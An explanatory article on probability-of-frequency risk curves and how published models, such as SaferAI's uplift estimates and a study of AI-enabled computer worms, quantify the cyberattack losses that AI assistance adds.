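# Building a probability-of-frequency risk curve for AI-enabled harm

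## What is a probability-of-frequency risk curve?

A probability-of-frequency risk curve is a graph that shows how often harm of at least a given size occurs, and how sure risk analysts are of those rates. The horizontal axis measures damage, in dollars, deaths or some other unit. The vertical axis measures frequency, usually in events per year. A single risk curve is a falling line on these axes. Because nobody knows the true rates of rare events, the full graph has many such lines, each with a probability of being the right one.

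The format grew out of the safety analysis of nuclear reactors. Kaplan and Garrick, two American consultants who worked on reactor risk, gave it its standard form in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues cite that paper for their practice of estimating separately how often attackers start an attack, how likely the attack is to succeed, and how much harm follows.

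### Triplets and the staircase

"Risk" is a hard word to pin down. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define it, and that the committee gave up after four years. Kaplan and Garrick's own proposal was to treat risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An analyst answers by writing a list, and each line of the list is a triplet: a scenario s, its likelihood p and its consequence x. The risk is the complete list:

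R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

If the analyst leaves out the middle term, likelihood, the result is a list of hazards, or sources of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is far greater in a rowboat than in an ocean liner. An AI model's skill at finding software flaws is likewise a hazard. To judge the risk, someone must also estimate who will use it, how often and against what defences.

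To turn a list of scenarios into a curve, the analyst sorts them by damage and keeps a running total of their likelihoods, starting from the worst. The four scenarios below and all their numbers are invented, and the likelihoods are given as yearly frequencies.

| Scenario | Damage | Frequency per year | Frequency of this damage or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware locks a water company's office systems | $10 million | 0.5 | 0.622 |
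| Attackers halt a fuel pipeline for a week | $100 million | 0.1 | 0.122 |
| A blackout hits a large city | $1 billion | 0.02 | 0.022 |
| A regional power grid fails for weeks | $10 billion | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The last column is a running total from the bottom row upward. Only the grid failure does $10 billion of damage, so the bottom entry is 0.002. Two scenarios do $1 billion or more, so the next entry up is 0.002 + 0.02 = 0.022. The total reaches 0.622 for any of the four scenarios. Plotted against damage, these totals form a staircase that descends to the right. Its height at a given damage is the exceedance frequency. At $1 billion, this is 0.022 events per year, or about one every 45 years.

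The curve has steps only because the list of scenarios is short. It is level between $100 million and $1 billion, which would mean that no attack could cause damage between those amounts. But each scenario is really a category of events, such as blackouts of many sizes, each with slightly different damage. Kaplan and Garrick therefore draw a smooth line through the steps and call it the risk curve. Analysts usually plot it with logarithmic scales on both axes because damage and frequency each range over many powers of ten. The line levels off at its left end at the frequency of any damage at all, and falls steeply at its right end towards the largest damage possible.

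One objection is that the list of scenarios is never complete, and that the dangerous ones are those nobody thought of. Critics raised it against the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 American report with the best-known early risk curves. Kaplan and Garrick accept the point and add a row called "other" for everything missing from the list. The analyst estimates its likelihood like that of any other row, using at least the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet. This row completes the list, but the analyst must still guess how much damage an unimagined event would do. The fact that no such event has happened is also weak evidence when a new technology has only just made such events possible.

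### Why the curve and not the average

TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives probability times consequence as an often-used definition of risk. For the table above, the four products are $5 million, $10 million, $20 million and $20 million a year, and their sum, $55 million, is the expected annual loss. This sum also equals the area under the staircase. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* works through the same relation for two accidents.

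Kaplan and Garrick find the definition misleading, and would replace "times" with "and". In the last two rows of the table, the city blackout and the grid failure each contribute $20 million a year, so the product definition makes them the same risk, even though one does ten times as much damage and happens a tenth as often. Fifty-five small break-ins a year at $1 million each would also total $55 million, with no chance of a blackout.

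How much this matters depends on who bears the loss. For a government that can absorb any of the four events and will be around for centuries, $55 million may be a sensible yearly budget figure. A power company can't rely on that average if a single $10 billion loss would bankrupt it. Kaplan and Garrick allow that an analyst can reduce a curve to one number by weighting each level of damage according to how bad it is and averaging, but they think this loses a lot of information. The number does make any two risks comparable, which the curves may not. When two curves cross, one design is worse for small accidents and the other for large ones, so neither is simply "riskier".

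### Frequency and probability

The middle term of the triplet is hard to define because two schools have disagreed for two centuries about what a probability is. One holds that it is the result of repeated experiments, and so a fact about the world, while the other holds that it is a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick think both schools are right but are talking about different things, so they give each thing its own name. A *frequency* is the outcome of a run of trials. The run may lie in the future or exist only as a thought experiment, but the frequency is still a definite number that someone could in principle count. A *probability* measures someone's state of knowledge.

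Frequency gives people a scale for stating how strongly they believe something. Kaplan and Garrick imagine a basket of well-mixed coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Before a blind draw, everyone has some degree of confidence that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. They define that degree of confidence as a probability of 0.632. A person can then give a horse a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow and mean something precise, even though the race will be run only once.

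Their main example is a coin. Someone can ask for the probability of heads on the next toss, and the answer is one number. Or someone can announce 10,000 tosses and ask what fraction will come up heads. That fraction, written φ, is a frequency. Nobody knows it yet, so an honest answer is a whole curve, p(φ), which shows how probable each value of φ is. This is the "probability of frequency" in the name of the format. The second answer contains the first, since the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of φ, weighted by how probable each value is:

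P(heads) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The reverse does not hold, as a variation on the example shows. Ann has an ordinary coin. Ben's coin came from a joke shop and is equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, but Ann's curve for φ is a narrow peak at 0.5, while Ben's is a pair of spikes at 0 and 1. Ann therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.25, and Ben gives it 0.5. After one toss, Ben knows which kind of coin he has, but Ann has learned almost nothing about hers. A single probability for the next trial does not distinguish these two states of knowledge, which differ in how likely they make a run of bad outcomes and in how much a new observation should change them.

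Kaplan later sorted the uses of these ideas into three formats. Frequency alone suits repetitive situations, and probability alone suits a one-shot venture, such as a mission to Mars. Probability of frequency suits a situation that repeats, or that an analyst can imagine repeating, when nobody has yet run the trials. Kaplan calls this last format the most general and powerful, but it is doubtful that the imagined trials make sense for some AI risks, especially loss of control.

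Any frequency also needs a unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can look safe or dangerous depending on which event is considered. If one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, the risk per conversation is tiny, but a billion conversations a year would lead to a hundred such harms on average. A yearly frequency also differs from the probability of at least one event in a year. The 0.622 in the table's top row means an average of 0.622 events a year. If attacks arrive independently, the probability of at least one in a given year is about 46%. The two figures are nearly equal for rare events, so people often confuse them without consequence.

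### A family of curves

Kaplan and Garrick remark that when an analyst presents a risk curve, someone invariably asks how confident the analyst is in it. The question makes sense if the vertical axis shows frequency, but it is muddled if the axis shows probability, because the curve then already expresses the analyst's confidence. If the same course of action were repeated a great many times, the records would give one definite curve, Φ(x), showing how often damage of x or more occurred. Nobody has run that experiment, so the analyst is unsure which curve it would produce, and can express that uncertainty by assigning probabilities to the candidate curves. Kaplan and Garrick call this family of curves, together with the probabilities, the second-level definition of risk.

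Take the invented example again, at damage of $1 billion or more. Suppose the analyst considers three curves. The first puts the exceedance frequency at 0.005 a year (one event in 200 years) and has a probability of 40%. The second is the staircase from the table, at 0.022 a year, with a probability of 50%. The third, at 0.1 a year, or one event in ten years, has the remaining 10%. The first two together have 90% of the probability, so the analyst can read this point of the graph aloud as follows: *we are 90% confident that attacks doing $1 billion of damage or more occur no more often than 0.022 times a year.*

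To finish the graph, the analyst repeats this at every level of damage and joins the points, which gives a 90% curve, a 50% curve and so on. If the candidate curves cross, the 90% curve may follow one candidate at low damage and another at high damage, so it may not match any single candidate. Also, an analyst who is 90% confident at $1 billion and 90% confident at $10 billion may be less than 90% confident of both together.

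The family also contains the simpler, first-level answer. At $1 billion, the average of the three frequencies, each weighted by its probability, is

0.4 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.022 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.023 per year

Kaplan and Garrick show that this average is the first-level probability, just as the average of φ is the probability of heads on the next toss. The single curve can therefore be recovered from the many. (They count occurrences per trial. With yearly rates and independent arrivals, the probability of at least one such attack next year is 2.2%, close to the average of 0.023.) The average is slightly above the 90% reading because the curve that the analyst gives only a one-in-ten chance of being right has such a high frequency that it contributes almost half of the total. This is common with rare and damaging events, and a reader who sees only the average cannot tell whether it reflects a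 broad consensus around 0.023 or a small probability of a much higher frequency.

The graph does not determine which curve a regulator should act on. A cautious regulator might plan for the 95% curve. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* also mentions the opposite policy of using a low percentile to avoid needless regulation, while accepting that this may underestimate the risk.

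### Two kinds of uncertainty

Even an analyst who knew that the frequency was 0.022 could not say whether a $1 billion attack would come next year. This chance variation, which would remain if every rate were known, is *aleatory* uncertainty. Uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the frequency is 0.005 or 0.1, is *epistemic*. On the graph, each curve describes the aleatory uncertainty, and the spread between curves is the epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty and Uncertainties*, a set of lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses a safety relief valve as an example. Uncertainty about how many times the valve will work before it fails is aleatory, and uncertainty about the true value of its failure rate is epistemic.

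More evidence reduces only the second kind of uncertainty, which is about the frequency itself. The NRC slides compare the emergency diesel generators at American nuclear plants, which failed 214 times in 75,452 demands, with explosive valves, which failed 3 times in 713. The failure rates are similar, roughly 0.3% and 0.4%. But the probability curve for the generators has a sharp peak, while the curve for the valves is wide because chance could easily have produced one failure or six instead of three.

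Analysts make such adjustments with Bayes' theorem. They multiply the probability of each candidate frequency by the probability of the evidence if that frequency were correct, and rescale the results to add up to one. For example, if attacks arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of 20 years without a $1 billion attack is 14% at a frequency of 0.1 a year and 90% at 0.005. After 20 such years, the analyst's probabilities move from 40%, 50% and 10% to about 52%, 46% and 2%, and the average frequency falls from 0.023 to 0.015. The result depends on the assumption of a constant rate, which is a serious limitation where attackers' tools change every few months.

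The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of convenience. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, note that modellers call an uncertainty epistemic when they see a way to reduce it, and aleatory when they do not. An insurer treats a criminal group's next target as random even though the group has already chosen it. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer. Following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they also claim that two rational observers with the same total evidence must arrive at the same family of curves. This ideal is useful because it directs arguments about risk towards the evidence, but real experts never share all their evidence, and they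 disagree.

### Why AI misuse suits the format

Applying this to attackers who use AI requires three more terms. The *baseline* is the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. *Uplift* is the change from the baseline that AI causes, usually expressed as a multiplier, so an uplift of 2 on the number of attacks means twice as many attacks. *Severity* is the damage that one event does if it happens.

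Cyberattacks recur, as the frequency axis requires. Victims, police and insurers have years of records from before attackers had capable AI, so the baseline comes from counts, at least for ordinary attacks. So far, AI has increased the number and speed of attacks more than their variety. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

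The size of the effect is less certain. Three weeks earlier, when the same agency's chief warned of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks to come, experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Data on harm that investigators can trace directly to AI are scarce, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, so modellers turn to expert judgement. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put the same attack scenario to nine cybersecurity experts, the estimates varied far more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions.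 Multiplying the baseline by a single best guess at uplift would hide the experts' disagreement, whereas a family of curves shows it as the distance between the curves.

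## What do the published models of AI-aided cyberattacks calculate?

The main published estimates of what AI adds to cyberattack losses come from SaferAI, the research organisation behind the two 2025 papers by Murray and colleagues. For each kind of attack, their method calculates the expected annual loss as a product of four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

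The first three factors together give the frequency of successful attacks, and the fourth is their severity. The researchers estimate all four for the baseline, and again for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI system of a given skill. The ratio between the two results is the uplift.

### Nine kinds of attack

Cyberattacks are too varied for one model, so Murray and colleagues sort them by who attacks, what they attack and how. They rate attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute, which runs from hobbyists (OC1, for "operational capacity 1") to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They take the targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors. They narrow the possible combinations to nine scenarios by favouring kinds of attack that have happened before and dropping near-duplicates, unrealistic cases such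 as hobbyists attacking a power grid, and cases where they expect AI to make little difference.

| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur (OC1) | Small or medium-sized firm | Phishing, then diverting an invoice payment |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small organisation with sensitive data | Data theft with purchased passwords, then extortion |
| One to three criminals (OC2) | Small or medium-sized firm | Phishing to steal passwords for resale |
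| About ten professionals (OC3) | Bank, retailer or telecoms company | Flooding its servers with traffic |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Small or medium-sized firm | Ransomware |
| About ten professionals (OC3) | Large firm | Ransomware |
| State-level hackers (OC4) | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage |
| State-level hackers (OC4) | Multi-state electricity utility | Sabotage |
| Top state cyber unit (OC5) | Weapons manufacturer | Espionage |

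Only the two sabotage scenarios are attacks on infrastructure. In the larger one, hackers break into a utility with 7 to 9 million customers, cross from its office network into the systems that control the grid, and cut power to about a million customers. The other targets a smaller utility, and the ransomware pair also includes a smaller firm. Comparing the targets in each pair is meant to show whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger and better-defended ones.

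### The ransomware baseline

Murray and colleagues publish their full calculations for one baseline, ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers encrypt the victim's files, steal copies, and demand money to unlock the files and to keep the copies private.

To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers start from about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its developers and carry out the attacks. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of ten people, that 40% of those groups target firms of this size, that 40% of those both encrypt and steal data, and that 29% of those get in through a flaw in internet-facing software. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

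The model bases its number of attempts per year on three rough estimates. A ten-person team would have enough working hours for about 150, past numbers of victims suggest 350, and a team that wants one payout a month would need 400. The model uses 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

The chance of success comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. Nine of these can fail in the ransomware model, and an attack succeeds only if all nine work. An attacker must get into the network, run malicious code there, gain administrator rights, map the network, spread through it, gather data, stay in contact with the malware, send the data out and encrypt the files. Each step has a probability that assumes the previous step has worked, so the probabilities multiply:

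0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

No step is harder than a coin toss, yet only about one attempt in 16 gets through.

The damage per success has two parts. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the ransom adds $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery, including lost business, costs another $650,000. The total is about $0.8 million, and the baseline is

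10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

The first three factors give 128 successful attacks a year. About four-fifths of the loss is the cost of recovery, not ransom.

As a check, the researchers scale up the ransom income of these ten groups to all affiliates and get about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms paid worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only ransom payments, which are the smaller part of the loss.

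The calculation also changes units in a way that the check does not detect. Records from LockBit, once the most active ransomware service, show about three victims a year per affiliate. In the count of attackers, an affiliate can be a group of ten people, but the estimate of attempts treats three or four successes a year as the figure for one person, which implies 30 to 40 for a group. The baseline of 12.8 successes per group is therefore about four times too high if the LockBit figure describes a group, and about a third of the right figure if it describes one person. An error of that size would matter a great deal in nuclear engineering, but it is small compared with the uncertainty that AI adds.

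### From benchmark scores to uplift

To estimate the uplift, Murray and colleagues start with AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They looked at two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench consists of about 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find.

They rank each benchmark's tasks from easiest to hardest and describe an AI system's skill by the hardest task it can solve. However, real systems can solve hard tasks while failing easier ones. The best performer on BountyBench that they knew of, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. They add these ranks to get 113, then add the ranks from 1 upward for as long as the total stays below 113. The first 14 ranks add up to 105, and including the 15th would bring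 the total to 120, so the system counts as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

Experts then estimate, for example, how many groups would attempt such attacks if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and every easier one. Each of the four factors, and each step of the attack, depends on one of the two benchmarks. Some of these links are weak. The size of the ransom depends on Cybench because performance on its cryptography puzzles may indicate how well attackers can encrypt files, though the researchers concede that ransoms probably have little to do with either benchmark. In a reply about SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a member of the team calls the reliance on two benchmarks "probably the main limitation" and doubts that much can be learned from benchmark scores about the likely impact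 of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

The scores are also old. The researchers' "state of the art" is the AI of October 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and the best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. They also ask about "saturated" benchmarks, meaning an AI system that can solve the hardest task they selected from each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that saturation is a growing problem for AI benchmarks in general. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, their scores are too close together to show which system is stronger, so the scores can't be used to estimate how much more risk the stronger one poses.

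### Human and simulated experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. They worked only on the small-firm ransomware scenario, which has ten factors to estimate at each of five levels of AI skill, so each expert had 50 questions to answer. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop, led by people with strong forecasting records, and answered again.

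Much of the disagreement was about what holds attackers back. On the number of groups, some experts said technical skill was never the main barrier. A newcomer has to gain the trust of a ransomware service such as LockBit, which used to demand a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to manage alone with old ransomware code that anyone can download. The counterargument was that victims pay only gangs whose names they know. On the number of attempts, experts weighed AI's potential to do much of the slow technical work against the fact that a gang that attacks more often is easier to catch. They were especially divided over whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at extorting money.

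Some of the answers look careless. One expert's value for AI-aided attackers was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of AI skill. An expert whose answer is far from the rest of the group's has reason to be less sure, and should give a wider range. But the correlation between an answer's distance from the group and the width of its range averaged only 0.38, and was as low as 0.08 for one expert.

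The nine experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, because answering fifty questions for each would have taken them months. For the other eight, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. The same model's score set the current level on Cybench. One human expert checked the model's answers for implausible values.

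Humans and simulated experts both worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average. Their estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human estimates were also more lopsided, with a few very high values that pulled the mean above the middle half of the distribution. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from a more skilled AI system, although their instructions said that it could do everything the less skilled one could.

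Nobody has measured the true uplift, and only nine volunteers gave estimates, so the human estimates may not be more accurate. But the comparison shows that the results for the other eight scenarios, including both kinds of sabotage, could have been several times higher if people had supplied the estimates.

### What the calculation gives

Murray and colleagues combine the estimates by turning each expert's answer into a probability distribution and using Monte Carlo sampling, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. In each round, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. Each round uses only one expert because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more attempts. If experts were mixed within a round, high and low estimates would partly cancel, and the result would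 look too certain.

After 100,000 rounds with the simulated experts, the results for ransomware against small firms are as follows.

| Quantity | AI skill | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker groups | October 2025 | 3.7 | 12 | 58 |
| Attacker groups | Benchmarks saturated | 5.1 | 18 | 64 |
| Attempts per group per year | October 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
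| Attempts per group per year | Benchmarks saturated | 72 | 250 | 712 |
| Expected annual loss | October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Expected annual loss | Benchmarks saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

With the AI of October 2025, the top of the range for the expected annual loss is about 200 times the bottom. The small gap between the most likely value, $103 million, and the $102 million baseline doesn't measure how much AI adds, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while $103 million is the peak of a skewed distribution whose mean is higher. To measure the uplift, the researchers run the sampling for the baseline too and compare the two means.

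By that measure, the AI of October 2025 raises the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. This proportion is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, since the researchers chose the scenarios partly because they expected uplift. The estimates are higher still for an AI system that saturates the benchmarks. According to the simulated experts in the large-utility scenario, existing AI could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks on software, but such a system probably could.

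The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained that clumsy AI tools might slow down skilled attackers. But part of the fall probably comes from the shape of the estimates. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the sampling uses a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

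A best guess of 10 with limits of 1 and 40 gives a mean of 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but gives limits of 5 and 15, the mean drops to 10. Narrowing three factors in this way would cut the expected loss by about 60%, even though nobody had changed their best guess. Murray and colleagues noticed that their simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

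The researchers also use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to work out how much of the uplift comes from each factor. Because the four factors multiply, their logarithms add, so each factor's share is the logarithm of its multiplier divided by the total of all four logarithms. (A multiplier below one has a negative share, and the total uses the logarithms' absolute values.) Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 1.5 and damage by 1.1. The expected loss rises almost fourfold, and the shares are 50%, 13%, 29% and 7%, in that order.

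In the results, no factor is the largest contributor in every scenario. The number of attempts is never the largest, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure. It matters which factor grows, because more attacks raise the risk curve while more damaging attacks stretch it to the right.

The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence on whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger targets. The ransomware scenarios showed no clear sign of this, since the number of groups attacking small firms grew but the number attacking large firms hardly did. In the sabotage scenarios, the large utility had a bigger increase in attackers than the small one, especially with saturated benchmarks, but a smaller increase in successful attacks.

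### What the method leaves out

Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' reactions because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster. They also assume that attackers can bypass any safeguards in the AI system. Both choices raise the estimates. However, multiplying a baseline by an uplift factor underestimates the risk of attacks that do not happen yet. If no amateur has ever tried to sabotage a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, and the estimate stays at zero whatever the uplift.

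In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and four colleagues proposed an alternative that takes more account of defence. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the chances of another. Evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. SaferAI's models are already simple networks of this kind. Jackson and colleagues propose larger ones that include defenders' precautions and calculate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a threshold, at which point a regulator might order an audit or a pause in deployment.

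Bayesian networks are complex to build because the modeller needs a probability for every combination of a node's causes. A node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 of them. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* leaves open whether one big network or several smaller ones would work better.

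People from both projects later wrote *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* together, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, so it is not an outside review. Jackson and colleagues sort the open questions into five groups: the structure of models, their scope, the evidence that goes into them, how to validate and update them, and who should be in charge of them.

Most current models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Correcting this is laborious because modelers must consider how each pair of factors is related, and five factors form 10 pairs while ten form 45. A set of chosen scenarios also covers only part of the risk, so its total is closer to a lower bound, but a regulator setting a safety threshold needs an upper bound. The baseline is also becoming harder to estimate, because data on attacks without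 AI will run out as criminals come to use AI routinely in ways that outsiders can't see.

Validation is the hardest of the five. Engineers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that concern AI modellers have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing the model's parts instead. For example, a randomised trial could measure how much AI helps novices with one step of an attack, and modellers could compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues also expect the field to need several models with different assumptions, as climate science does. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but the same result for which of three defences would reduce it most, and that may be enough to choose a defence.

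The workshop participants wanted independent evaluators, and thought no organisation should both sell services to an AI developer and audit it. They also favoured publishing the general findings of risk models while restricting sensitive details to trusted bodies. Restricting those details would limit misuse, but fewer people could then find mistakes such as a change of unit halfway through a calculation.

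### An average, not a curve

Legal thresholds tend to concern single events. California's Senate Bill 53, an example given by Jackson and colleagues, defines catastrophic risk by events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To apply the damage threshold, a regulator would want to know the frequency of events that cause more than $1 billion in damage.

SaferAI's calculation does not supply that number. Each round of sampling produces one possible value of the expected annual loss, which is the area under one possible risk curve. The result is a probability distribution over those areas, with no information about the shapes of the curves. It expresses epistemic uncertainty about an average and leaves out aleatory uncertainty. The 95th percentile of $1.75 billion means there is a 5% probability that the long-run average annual loss is higher than that, not that losses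 will exceed $1.75 billion in one year out of 20.

For ransomware against small firms, little is lost. If 128 successful attacks a year arrive independently, the standard deviation of the yearly number is √128, or about 11, which is 9% of the average. In 19 years out of 20 there would be between roughly 106 and 150 attacks. Differences in damage between victims add some variation, but a firm with $50 million in revenue can hardly lose $1 billion. Next to a 200-fold uncertainty about the average itself, chance is a minor matter. (This changes if one cause can produce many attacks together.)

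Suppose that saboteurs black out part of a grid once every five years on average and do $500 million of damage each time. The expected annual loss is $100 million, about the same as for ransomware, but the loss would be zero in 82% of years and at least $500 million in the rest. The average doesn't show this difference from ransomware, just as it didn't distinguish the blackout from the grid failure in the invented table.

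In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues give two examples of claims that a risk model could support. The first is the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a given sum, and the second is 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Their calculation produces claims of the second kind, which can substitute for the first kind only when attacks are frequent and no single attack dominates the total, as with ransomware against small firms.

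Under the heading "Tail risk", Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their experts estimated only averages. The range of $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery costs therefore describes uncertainty about the mean cost, not how much costs vary between victims. In principle, an estimate of the mean should account for rare disasters, but Murray and colleagues doubt that people can do this by intuition. They expect damage per attack to be fat-tailed, meaning that rare and extreme losses make up a substantial part of the total. They suggest modelling those losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount.

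## How likely are the costliest attacks, and can experts say?

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, asked experts and forecasters directly about extreme losses from worms. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without further work by the attacker, and the study considers only worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many computers. Respondents gave the probability that at least one such attack would do $10 billion of damage or more in 2026, first assuming no further progress in AI and then assuming that AI gives attackers a large uplift. The two answers are close to two readings of a risk curve at $10 billion.

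### What two worms cost

In May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, which infected about 230,000 computers. The next month Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine, and it infected about 670,000. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both estimates are uncertain, but these may be the most expensive cyberattacks ever.

The NotPetya estimate rests mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They added up the losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine, which totaled $1.8 billion. They also compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had not bought from them, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The combined $9.1 billion may be too high, because a sale that one firm loses can go to its rival, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company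 in Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. As a check, Halstead and Righetti start from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. They work out the cost per infected computer and apply it to other countries, adjusting for national income. This gives only $2.6 billion, but they trust it less because nobody can verify the minister's figure.

They estimate that WannaCry cost at most about $4 billion, assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection. Scaling up the losses of English hospitals gives about $1 billion, but they have little confidence in that figure.

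These doubts affect the frequency as well as the severity. Two worms have each done at least $1 billion of damage since 2009, a rate of about 0.13 a year. The record contains one event of $10 billion or more if the higher estimate for NotPetya is right, and none if the lower one is. Even one event in 16 years gives a 90% confidence interval of about 0.003 to 0.3 events a year.

Both worms could have done more damage. A researcher stopped most of WannaCry's damage after seven hours by triggering a kill switch that its makers had left in the code, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at a single country. WannaCry infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that pace would have meant 24 million infected computers and $210 billion of damage. Another five hours would have pushed infections past the number of vulnerable computers in the world and damage to $3.9 trillion.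 Halstead and Righetti consider such figures too high because defenders would have disconnected their machines, and because a company that has already shut down with a tenth of its computers infected loses little more when the rest are infected.

The cost of replacing hardware gives a lower estimate. If a worm destroyed 5% of the world's two billion computers and each cost $500 to replace, the total would be $50 billion. (Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion, which does not match their inputs.) Lloyd's, the insurance market, estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion from three hypothetical worms. Halstead and Righetti estimate losses on the order of $100 billion for worse variants of the 2017 worms. Security has improved since 2017, so they treat $150 billion as a rough ceiling for a worm today.

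### The skill that attackers lack

Halstead and Righetti argue that one skill, the development of "elite exploits", holds most attackers back. These exploits take deep control of very widely used software without the victim doing anything. Their main evidence comes from April 2017, when a group of hackers published tools it had stolen from the US National Security Agency, including exploits of this kind. By the end of June, North Korea and Russia had each used them in a worm. No other worm since 2009 has done comparable damage, although lone hackers regularly released worms until about 2005, when security was weaker. Elite exploits also appear to be scarce, since governments pay millions of dollars for them.

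But although anyone could download the stolen tools, only two states made highly destructive worms with them. Either the rest of the work is also beyond most lone hackers, or they had too little time before most users installed the fix that Microsoft had already released.

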